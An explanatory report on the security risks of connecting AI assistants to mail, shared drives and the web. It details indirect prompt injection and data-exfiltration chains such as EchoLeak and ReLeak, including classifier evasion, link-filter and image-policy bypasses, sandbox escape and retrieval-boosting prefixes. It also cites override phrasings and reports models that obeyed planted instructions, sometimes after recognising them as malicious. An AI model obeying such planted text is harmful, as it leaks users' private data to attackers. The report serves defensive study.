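# Connecting language models to email, internal databases and the open web: risks and access controls

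## What changes when a model retrieves from sources nobody has vetted?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text using patterns it learned in training. Training stops at some date and includes little of any organisation's private files, so a model on its own cannot tell an employee her company's current leave policy. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by having software fetch text relevant to a question and give it to the model, which answers from it.

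A model can retrieve text from a collection that someone has checked, such as a staff handbook. It can also retrieve from non-curated sources, such as a mailbox, a shared drive, a live database or the open web, whose contents nobody has vetted for the assistant's use. Connecting these sources makes an assistant much more useful, but it creates four problems. Strangers can plant instructions in text the model will read, private data can leak, people can see documents they have no right to read, and retrieved facts can be false or out of date.

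### How retrieval works

Some retrieval systems search with the user's own words, while others have the model rewrite the question as one or more queries. The software ranks the results and puts the top few into the context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer: its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved material. Because only a few results reach the model, the ranking largely determines which sources the answer draws on.

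Many systems search an index that they built beforehand. Software cuts every document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. When a question arrives, the software embeds it too and compares it with the stored chunks. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and a chunk's embedding d:

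similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score near 1 means that the vectors for the question and the chunk point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the two texts have little to do with each other. The software keeps the chunks with the highest scores, often after combining them with an ordinary keyword search. The score reflects how close the topic and wording are. It does not reflect who wrote the chunk, when they wrote it or whether it is true, unless the designer adds those factors separately. So anyone who can guess the question can write a text that ranks well for it.

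Alternatively, the assistant can make a live call. When the user asks a question, it sends a query to the mail server, database or search engine through that service's API (application programming interface, the set of requests a service accepts from other programs), and the service does the searching. A live call can find an email that arrived a minute ago, whereas an index misses anything added since its last update and may still contain files that have since been deleted or locked. But with a live call, a search engine receives the words of the query, and the owner of a web page learns which address the assistant requested, including any text added to that address.

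A connector is software that lets an assistant read from, and sometimes write to, an outside service through the service's API. It gains access with a token, a string of characters that the service issues after the user consents and that the connector uses in place of a password. Depending on the token, the connector may be able only to read mail, or also to send and delete it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, standardizes these connections so that a tool built once works with any assistant that supports the protocol. The programs that offer tools this way, known as MCP servers, also give the model a description of each tool, which is another way for outside text to reach it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes malicious servers that hide instructions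 in this text to extract data.

### What a curator supplies

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how much parental leave she gets and how to apply. The assistant searches only the staff handbook, which the human resources department wrote, a lawyer checked, and every employee may read. When the entitlement rose from twelve weeks to sixteen in January, the department deleted the old edition. The software retrieves the two or three chunks about leave, and the model answers that she gets sixteen weeks and that a form is due eight weeks before the leave starts.

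The model could still misread a passage, but this answer is trustworthy mostly because of work people did before anyone asked the question. A curator knows each document's authors and audience, checks its contents and removes old versions. Now the company connects the assistant to the employee's mailbox, the shared drive and a web search, and she asks the same question again.

Suppose an employee asks about parental leave, and the shared drive still holds a PDF of the 2023 handbook. Its passage on parental leave differs from the current one by a single number, so the two chunks have nearly identical embeddings and either could rank first. If both reach the context, the model has to choose between twelve weeks and sixteen, possibly without a date, because splitting a document into chunks tends to separate a passage from its title page. If it gives the old number, the employee may plan around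 a rule that lapsed in January.

Other items were never right. The drive contains a proposal for twenty weeks that management rejected, the mailbox contains a message from a colleague who misremembers the notice period, and the web search returns a law firm's page about the statutory entitlement in another country. Nobody meant any harm. Each text was fine for its intended readers, who knew that the proposal had not been adopted, or which country's law applied to them.

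The shared drive also holds a spreadsheet in which a manager tracks who is on leave, with medical reasons beside some names. When the assistant searched only the handbook, it did not need to know who was asking, because everyone could read all of it. On a shared drive, the documents it should return depend on who is asking, and a search by meaning will turn up a file that the person asking would probably never have found by browsing. Permission-aware retrieval is meant to prevent this by returning only items that person is allowed to read.

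The loss of known authors matters most for security, because anyone who has the employee's address can put text in her mailbox. A stranger can send what looks like a guide to parental leave and include instructions for the assistant. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content that a model will retrieve, so that it follows them instead of its user. The employee doesn't have to open the message, which only needs to rank well for something she asks. Researchers have written emails designed to do this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the email contained passages matched to likely questions, including one on leave of absence. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw. A permission filter does not stop this kind of attack, because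 the employee is allowed to read her own mail.

Curation has limits too. The dates an employee's manager agreed to last week may be in her mailbox but won't be in the employee handbook, which is why people connect mailboxes. Someone also has to pay for checking the handbook, and it goes out of date if nobody maintains it. Attackers can still plant text in a closed collection through any document that someone adds to it, but this is harder than planting text in a mailbox, because they have to get it past the human resources department rather than just send it to an email address.

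### Why instructions and data run together

A model cannot reliably treat the stranger's email purely as information, because of how the email reaches it. Software joins the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved chunks into a single sequence of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and the model runs the same computation over all of them. Developers put markers around the parts and train models to give the developer's and user's instructions more weight than retrieved text. Models then obey planted instructions less often, but this is a learned tendency that nothing in the model enforces as a rule. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to applications putting developer instructions and third-party text into one natural-language context, with no reliable mechanism to keep them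 apart.

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after this attack. The standard fix for SQL is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

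Forbidding a model to act on any instruction in retrieved text would break ordinary tasks. An employee who asks about leave wants the assistant to take "Submit the form eight weeks before your leave begins" seriously, and she may even ask it to follow the steps in an email from human resources. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what she asked for, and the assistant may not be able to determine either from the wording alone. A few successful tests are also weak evidence that an assistant will ignore planted instructions, because models vary from one run to the next and an assistant that ignored an instruction once may follow it the next time.

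*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of this attack. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, for example a user trying to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The paper pointed out that retrieval lets an attacker reach other people's assistants without having access to them, and it compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, and on applications they had built.

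Most of the routes they described are still the main ones. An attacker can put text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, and may use search-engine optimisation to raise the page's ranking. The text can be invisible to a human reader. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser, for example, picked up instructions that were hidden on the open page. An attacker can also email the text or trick a user into pasting it. A short planted instruction can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves little for a filter to detect in the original item.

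Greshake and colleagues also describe how a planted instruction could do more than steal data. It could make the model misreport a document or hide a source, and an email assistant that both reads and sends messages could pass the instruction on to the next mailbox, like a computer worm. They observed that attackers might not need to script the steps, because the model could work them out from a stated goal. Their demonstrations on the systems of early 2023 show that the attacks were possible but don't measure how often attackers succeed. Some assistants now keep long-term memory between sessions, and Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt that memory and so affect an unrelated conversation weeks later.

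Readers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its own rules. Willison argues that this confusion is harmful because it leads developers to assume that the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer and to dismiss the issue as the model vendor's problem. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and anything the assistant can access is at risk.

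### The lethal trifecta

Willison named three conditions for data theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. When an assistant has all three, an attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause it to send the user's private data to the attacker. Security specialists call this unauthorized transfer exfiltration.

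When the parental-leave assistant was limited to the handbook, it read nothing written by strangers and had no reason to contact the outside world. The mailbox alone meets two of the conditions, because it holds both private correspondence and messages that anyone can send. If the access token also permits sending mail, the mailbox meets the third by providing a way to send data out. A read-only token is safer, but the web search can also provide a way out. Any tool that makes a web request, whether to call an API or load an image, can carry data out in the address it requests. A link in the answer can do the same if the employee clicks on it.

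Willison supports the argument by listing products in which people had found such flaws, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Anthropic's Claude app for iOS. The list is good evidence that the pattern recurs across companies and models. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route by which data left. This suggests that the fixes mostly left the underlying weakness in place, so that the model could still follow a planted instruction but no longer had a way to send data out.

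That kind of repair works when one company controls the whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, so no single vendor can see that a harmless-looking calendar tool and a harmless-looking web tool together provide everything an attack needs. Sometimes a single connector provides all of it. GitHub, the code-hosting service, offered an MCP server that could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker can file. The server could also create pull requests (proposed code changes), through which the private material could leak.

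The trifecta tests only for data theft. An instruction can make the assistant misstate the leave policy or delete a message without an outside channel, and the old PDF misleads the employee without any attacker. The trifecta helps designers decide what to remove, because removing any one condition stops an attacker from stealing mail through the assistant. Willison advises users who mix their own tools to avoid the combination altogether. That advice is sound, but it is a lot to ask, because an assistant that reads mail, looks things up and sends replies is roughly what people want from a personal assistant.

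Companies now sell assistants that can retrieve text from unvetted sources. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and that they look for ways to help before the user asks. Such an assistant may therefore retrieve a stranger's text without being asked anything.

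In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 21 October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, Meta's rival agent, within a month and a half. About a quarter of them used it on any given day, which comes to at least 2.5 million people. Not all of them will have linked a mailbox, though email and calendar were among the most common connections after shopping. Zuckerberg also announced a "Confidential VM", a virtual machine (an isolated computing environment) designed so that even Meta cannot see a user's content. However, a stranger's email would still reach the model inside it.

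## How can a single email make an assistant leak private data?

A stranger's email does nothing just by sitting in a mailbox. For an attacker to steal data with it, the assistant's software first has to retrieve the email while answering some question. The model then has to obey the instructions inside, and the data has to have a way out to somewhere the attacker can read it. The chance that a single question causes a leak is the product of three probabilities:

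P(leak) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed) × P(exit open)

Each probability is conditional on the one before it. P(obeyed) is the chance that the model follows the instructions once they are in its context, and P(exit open) is the chance that the data gets out once the model has tried to send it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the email reaches the model on 30% of an employee's questions, the model follows its instructions in 5% of those cases, and half of the model's attempts to send data succeed. Then P(leak) is 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0075, or 0.75% per question. An employee who asks ten questions each working day asks 200 in four weeks. If the questions were independent, the chance of at least one leak in that time would be 1 − (1 − 0.0075)^200, or about 78%.

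The questions probably aren't independent. Whether an exit is open depends mostly on the product, so an exit the vendor has left open is open for every question. Suppose the 50% in the example means an even chance that the product has such an exit. Then there is a 50% chance that nothing will ever leak, and a 50% chance that the rate is 1.5% per question, which comes to about 95% over 200 questions. The overall chance of a leak is 48%, well below 78%. The other two factors also tend to carry over from one question to the next. An employee who never asks about the email's subject never retrieves it, and a filter that blocks the email once will tend to block it again. If all three factors were fixed from the start, the chance of a leak would stay at 0.75% however many questions she asked.

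If the average rate per question stays the same, this kind of dependence makes a leak less likely for any one employee. It also makes leaks cluster, because a vulnerability in the product exposes every employee of every customer at once. And an attacker whose first email fails can reword it and send another.

### How the email gets retrieved

Cosine similarity depends on the directions of the question's and the chunk's vectors, not on their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if they had only two, a question at (3, 4) and a chunk at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a chunk at (8, 6) would score the same. No particular score guarantees a place in the context, because the software keeps only the top few chunks. If it keeps five, the attacker's chunk has to outscore the fifth-best legitimate one, which the attacker usually can't see.

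A short email about one subject occupies one point in this space, so the software retrieves it only for questions close to that point. But a long email becomes many chunks, which can occupy many points. The attacker writes a section for each subject that employees are likely to ask about and repeats the same instructions in every section, so the software retrieves the instructions along with any of them.

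*Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (Ravia, 2025), the original research report on the flaw, calls this "RAG spraying". Ravia heads the team that found the flaw, then called Aim Labs and part of the security company Aim Security. Besides the passage on leave of absence, the team's email had sections on onboarding and common human-resources questions. Copilot retrieved this one long email for questions on various topics, though sending a separate email for each subject would also have worked on the same principle.

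The team also considered a subtler way to spread copies of an instruction, by making small random changes to the text, such as adding stray characters or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. A language model can still understand the result, but the text's embedding may change a lot. With OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002, the lowest similarity the team reported between a text and its altered copy was 0.7. The phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" have a higher similarity under the same model. An attacker could therefore misspell one instruction in many ways to cover a wide range of questions. The team left the trick out of EchoLeak because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, and so couldn't predict how the changes would affect the embeddings.

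Most earlier experiments did not measure how often a search would retrieve a planted text over genuine documents, as Chang, Bao and colleagues pointed out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (January 2026). In some, for example, the instructions were in the latest email and the user then asked about the latest email. The paper tested retrieval on eleven document collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems. The collections range from tens of thousands of documents to 8.8 million. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers added one hostile text and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

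The hostile text was a command to ignore everything else and give a fixed answer. On its own it never reached the top five results in any collection, unsurprisingly, since it had nothing to do with the questions. A program then searched for a short prefix that would bring the text closer to a given question. It tries thousands of random prefixes, uses the embedding model to measure how close each one brings the text to the question, and generates new prefixes similar to the best ones, repeating this for thirty rounds. An attacker needs only the embedding model's paid public API, not access to the documents or the model's internals. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the search cost $0.21 per question.

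Prefixes of five to ten tokens got the text into the top five almost every time on seven of the eleven collections. On harder ones, such as ArguAna (a set of debating arguments), the prefix needed around fifteen tokens to succeed more than 80% of the time. The best earlier method available to an outsider, copying the question in front of the text, worked only about 20% of the time on ArguAna.

The attack's success depended on how well the collection's documents already answered the question, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, the fifth-best legitimate document had an average similarity of 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and as high as 0.82 where it failed. This suggests that attackers succeed most easily on questions that an organisation's own files answer badly. It is also an argument for curating those files,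 since a good page on parental leave makes it harder for a hostile one to rank.

The attack is likely to succeed less often in practice. The attacker has to guess the question, although a rough guess is enough. When Chang and colleagues had the questions reworded, retrieval fell by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and it recovered once they optimised the prefix for several wordings at once. The attacker also benefits from knowing which embedding model the target uses. Prefixes built with a small Qwen model worked for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's model, although prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The paper covers only search by embeddings. Many products also match keywords or use a second model to reorder the results, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that either could weaken the attack.

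The prefixes make a text look odd, but a filter for odd text may still miss them. A standard filter measures perplexity, which is high for text that is hard for a language model to predict. The hostile texts had unusually high perplexity at first. But when the researchers repeated the text within the document, its perplexity fell below that of the legitimate documents, and the software still retrieved it.

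EchoLeak seems to conflict with the finding that plain hostile text never ranks high enough to be retrieved, because its email had no optimised prefix. I think the email's section headings explain the difference.

The headings placed each chunk close to a likely question, whereas the plain text in the benchmark was unrelated to any question. In a test on a real mailbox by Chang and colleagues, copying the question in front of the text was enough to get the text retrieved every time for three of four kinds of attack, and a little over half the time for the fourth.

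### Whether the model obeys

The mailbox came from the public email archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The researchers took one user's mail, generated ten questions that the user might ask, and planted one hostile email for each. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run Python code. In the most serious attack, the email contained instructions to run a script that would send an outside server the user's SSH keys, which are files that let their holder log in to other computers.

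With the optimised prefix, the assistant retrieved the hostile email for every question but ran the script in only 2% to 4% of attempts. The rate rose to between 72% and 80% when the researchers tried a system, also running on GPT-4o, in which a coordinating agent assigns work to several others. They suggest this happened because the agent that runs code never sees the email or the user's question. It receives the script from another agent on its team and treats it as a normal task.

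Obedience also depended on what the email requested. The single assistant that almost never ran the script sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 92% to 98% of attempts. Sending email is a routine part of an assistant's job, unlike running an unexplained script. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, ran the script more often than GPT-4o when working alone (22% to 26%) but less often in the team (36% to 42%). A model's P(obeyed) therefore varies with the request and with how the developer has divided up the work.

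These percentages are rough, since each comes from ten questions run five times. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rates are a poor guide to how newer models behave. The retrieval results should stay relevant longer, because they depend mainly on the embedding model and much less on the model that writes the answer.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak met all three conditions in a product that companies were already using. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, stored files, intranet pages and Teams chats. People outside the company can't use it, but they can email an employee. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, and the details came out on 11 June, after it was fixed. The public register of software flaws lists it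 as CVE-2025-32711. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, although in this case the victim did have to ask Copilot a question.

The email first had to get past a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them from the main model. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as though they were meant for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office email is full of requests, and the classifier missed this one. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic attacks to train on.

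Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions directed the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. The context could include the earlier conversation and any files or messages Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia considers it the central flaw in the chain.

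The attacker still had to get the data out. Microsoft had anticipated that a link in an answer could carry it, and Copilot removed links to outside sites. But in Markdown, the plain-text formatting that chat assistants use, a link's address can come straight after its text or on a separate line, connected to the text by a label. Copilot's filter caught only the first form.

A user has to click a link, but the browser fetches an image automatically to display it. The filter had the same gap for images. Aim Labs then ran into another defence, a Content Security Policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. The attacker's domain was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own domains were, so the team looked for one that would forward a request. An address belonging to SharePoint, Microsoft's intranet service, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the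 attacker's site. An address belonging to Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

The attacker also instructed Copilot not to cite the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers, and Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed there were none. The report gives no success rates, so it can't supply numbers for the formula. It does show that one attack could get past a classifier, a link filter and a content policy, all defences that security teams recommend.

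Copilot did all this within the victim's own permissions, so a permission filter would not have stopped it. Such a filter controls what Copilot can read, but not where the contents go afterwards. Tighter permissions would still have limited the damage, because the attacker could take only what the victim could access. An attack on a finance director's assistant could expose far more than the same attack on an intern's.

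### Later attacks

Other vendors' products had the same problem, as Willison had noted. In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that carries out long investigations on its own. If a user had connected Gmail and asked the tool to go through her messages, hidden instructions in one email could make it collect personal details and open a web address containing those details. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the attack didn't rely on her browser loading an image, and her employer's network had no outgoing request to detect. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published it.

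The next notable attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, began with a link instead of an email. The victim had to click the link, which the attacker had prepared, and this click took the place of retrieval in the formula. The security company Varonis discovered the attack. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), a June 2026 entry in a database of AI incidents, lists it as CVE-2026-42824 and notes that Microsoft has patched it. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and MFA codes among the data at risk. MFA codes are the short codes that many services send to confirm a login, so a thief who acts quickly could use one to help get into another account.

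On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs, the team behind EchoLeak, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team joined Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on. Each starts with an email that the employee need not open and continues when she asks Copilot an ordinary question. Microsoft's defences against planted instructions failed to block any of the three, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not carry out direct commands but could be fooled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests, much as in EchoLeak.

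The three attacks differ in how the data gets out. In one, Copilot put the data in the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server, as Teams had done in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted image domains that Ravia published in 2025. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had used a similar route through Bing.

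Another attack used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to the company's online storage. The planted instructions made Copilot include a link in the document with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers then followed the link while processing the stored file in the background. In Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

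The remaining exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs for jobs such as analysing a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should allow no network traffic in or out, according to Microsoft's documentation. The researchers broke through this isolation, and the code then sent the data directly to an outside server. Antipov reports that a review raised the flaw's severity score from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, but nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected them.

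Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal gives the date of each fix:

| Exit | Identifier | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| Link in a generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Image loaded through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Even so, the Bing route stayed open for at least twelve weeks after Cato reported it.

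Cato concludes that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells security for AI systems, but the record mostly supports it. An outside email could still reach the model, and the model could still follow instructions in it. Copilot had also gained new abilities, which created two of the three routes for data to leave. Because each new feature may open another route, closing them one at a time is slow, so some designers try to restrict them from the start.

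ReLeak also shows why an average rate of obedience can be misleading. Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test cases, study how Copilot refused them and adjust the next attempt. Copilot evidently refused some of them, and we can't tell from three successful attacks how many failed. But an attacker who can test with little effort will send only the version that works. If a model obeys one wording in a thousand and the attacker has found it, P(obeyed) for the email that arrives may be close to 1.

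When it published, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks using these flaws. That is only partly reassuring, because a theft of this kind would be hard to notice. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an investigator would have to examine outside emails from the period, Copilot answers that contain image addresses, the browser's outgoing requests, and logs of Copilot's searches. The investigator would then have to match the email, the question and the outgoing request. With the generated files, the request came from Microsoft's servers after the chat ended, so the customer's browser logs would not have recorded it.

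## How common are planted instructions on real web pages and in real mail?

Researchers built EchoLeak and ReLeak as demonstrations, so neither attack is evidence of how often strangers plant instructions for other people's assistants. That is easier to measure on the open web, because anyone can download a large sample of it. Mailboxes are private, and most of the evidence about them comes from companies that sell email security.

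Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count so far of planted instructions on the web. They used about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched every page for 3,963 phrasings they had compiled as typical of planted instructions, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions or take on a new role.

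A match proves little, since articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped similar matches, inspected the groups, and checked doubtful cases one at a time. They kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to a machine. Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, they kept 12,075, which appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million URLs.

The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for servers, including ones that no other site links to. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages. The extra searches returned only material that matched a phrase, so they add examples but can't be used to estimate a rate.

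Most of the instances are copies, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Some templates appear almost entirely on one site. A request for a story on a given topic appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, so one site owner's decision can noticeably change the rate per page.

### Who plants them, and why

The sites' own operators planted 78.4% of the instances. Another 20.1% were in material that people post on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 1.4% were in user comments and similar contributions. Operators who write instructions to AI systems on their own sites often want to keep their work out of a training set or annoy the companies collecting it, and they are usually not committing a crime.

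Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by purpose. The counts overlap because one text can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
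| Promoting a person, product or site | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The paper classes disruption as offensive, but the motive is often hard to tell. Some texts that demand random numbers also forbid AI companies from training on the page. Others look like jokes, such as a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. A few contain commands that would delete files or database tables if an agent obeyed them.

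Operators who want to expose bots usually ask any AI to include a certain phrase in its reply. An employer can use this to spot job applications written by a machine. Other operators ask the AI to open a specific web address, so that its visit appears in the server's log. EchoLeak used the same mechanism to extract data, but the purpose here is fairly innocent.

People who plant instructions to promote themselves usually have a particular kind of program in mind. A job applicant hides text asking a screening program to give her the top score, and a business asks for positive reviews only. The thirteen attempts at data theft were crude. Nine were requests for the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, and four were requests for secrets such as API keys.

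User comments are the web's closest equivalent to a stranger's email, because an outsider puts the text on a site that readers may trust. The researchers found instructions planted by users on 127 pages in Common Crawl, about one in nine million.

### Where the text sits

About 70% of the instances are in parts of a page that a browser never displays. Just over half of all instances are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. Others are in comments in the page's code or in data meant for search engines. The reviewers accepted every match in a header as genuine, reasoning that ordinary headers don't contain such phrases.

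One template appears on 1,018 hosts, nearly always once per host, and 1,017 hosts send a header called X-LLM. These are probably the same hosts. If so, many people copied one piece of server configuration, which accounts for about half of the 2,042 hosts in the study.

Another 4,608 instances were in elements that a browser could display. When the researchers opened those pages in January 2026, only 236 of the texts were visible. About a third were gone, and 2,703 were hidden by means such as matching the text's colour to the background or placing another element on top.

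The practice isn't new. Of the sampled pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained planted instructions. This figure doesn't measure growth, because the sample excluded pages whose instructions had been removed before October 2025.

### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different instructions, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The forms were plain text without the HTML (the code that structures a web page), the page with its HTML, the server's raw response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it.

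| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) obeyed planted instructions in plain text most often, 8% of the time. The other groups of models obeyed them between 2.4% and 3.4% of the time. The average for plain text across all 13 models was 3.9%, which is the right figure to compare with the 0.2% to 1.1% for structured pages because both cover the same models.

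The rates probably drop because HTML lets the model see that a passage sits in a comment or has invisible styling. Plain text removes those clues, so a hidden command looks like any other sentence. The rates are also low partly because some pages were too long for the model to process. Excluding failed runs raises the rates only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so failures explain little of the difference.

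The plain-text figure may be too low. Stripping a page to its text normally removes headers and comments, so the model would never have received an instruction stored there.

The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the planted instruction in 25% of their trials, compared with 5% for the small models. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but followed it anyway.

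If an assistant summarised pages at random, it would obey roughly one planted instruction for every three million pages (eight pages per million multiplied by 3.9%). But assistants read pages that rank well for the user's question. This could make the risk lower, because planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, or higher, because attackers will try to rank for the questions that matter to them.

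Most of these instructions were not written for the assistant that read them. A site operator who demands random numbers from any crawler doesn't know which model will read the page or what its task will be. A real attacker can choose a product, learn what it does, and make the request look like part of its job. That resemblance mattered a great deal in the tests on Enron mail. The low rates are therefore reassuring about the text now on the web, but they are weak evidence about tailored attacks.

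The trials also covered only summaries. Khodayari and colleagues measured whether the planted text changed the model's answer, but did not test whether an agent with access to tools would follow the planted instructions.

### What a keyword search misses

A keyword search finds only the phrasings on its list. It would probably have missed a web page written like EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. It also misses most instructions in other languages, text inside images, pages behind a login, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a minimum.

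This weakens one of their findings. They report that 99% of the instances contain an explicit command to drop the current task, and they conclude that defences should check for such commands first. But these commands were a large part of what they searched for. The search was bound to find blunt instructions, so we can't infer from it that subtle ones are rare.

A classifier that judges meaning could find more of the disguised text. The researchers considered this too expensive to run on more than a billion pages, and a language model used as a detector could itself follow the instructions it reads.

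*AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's study of Common Crawl, first used software to search for common phrasings of planted instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. Gemini could remove false matches, but it could not catch disguised text that the keyword search had missed.

Google's results resemble those of Khodayari and colleagues. Google found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, including one attempt to send them to a page that never finishes loading. Some site authors only wanted AI summaries to include useful context. Google found few attempts at data theft, and no significant use of the working attacks that security researchers had published in 2025.

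Google also repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is the best available evidence of growth, but Google gave no counts, so the increase could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Security companies have published more worrying individual cases. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes a scam page selling "military glasses". Hidden text on the page was meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewing system in actual use.

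Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found, some aimed at financial fraud or stealing API keys. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Zscaler, found sites that try to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These cases show that some people plant instructions for money, but not how many do.

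### Planted instructions in mail

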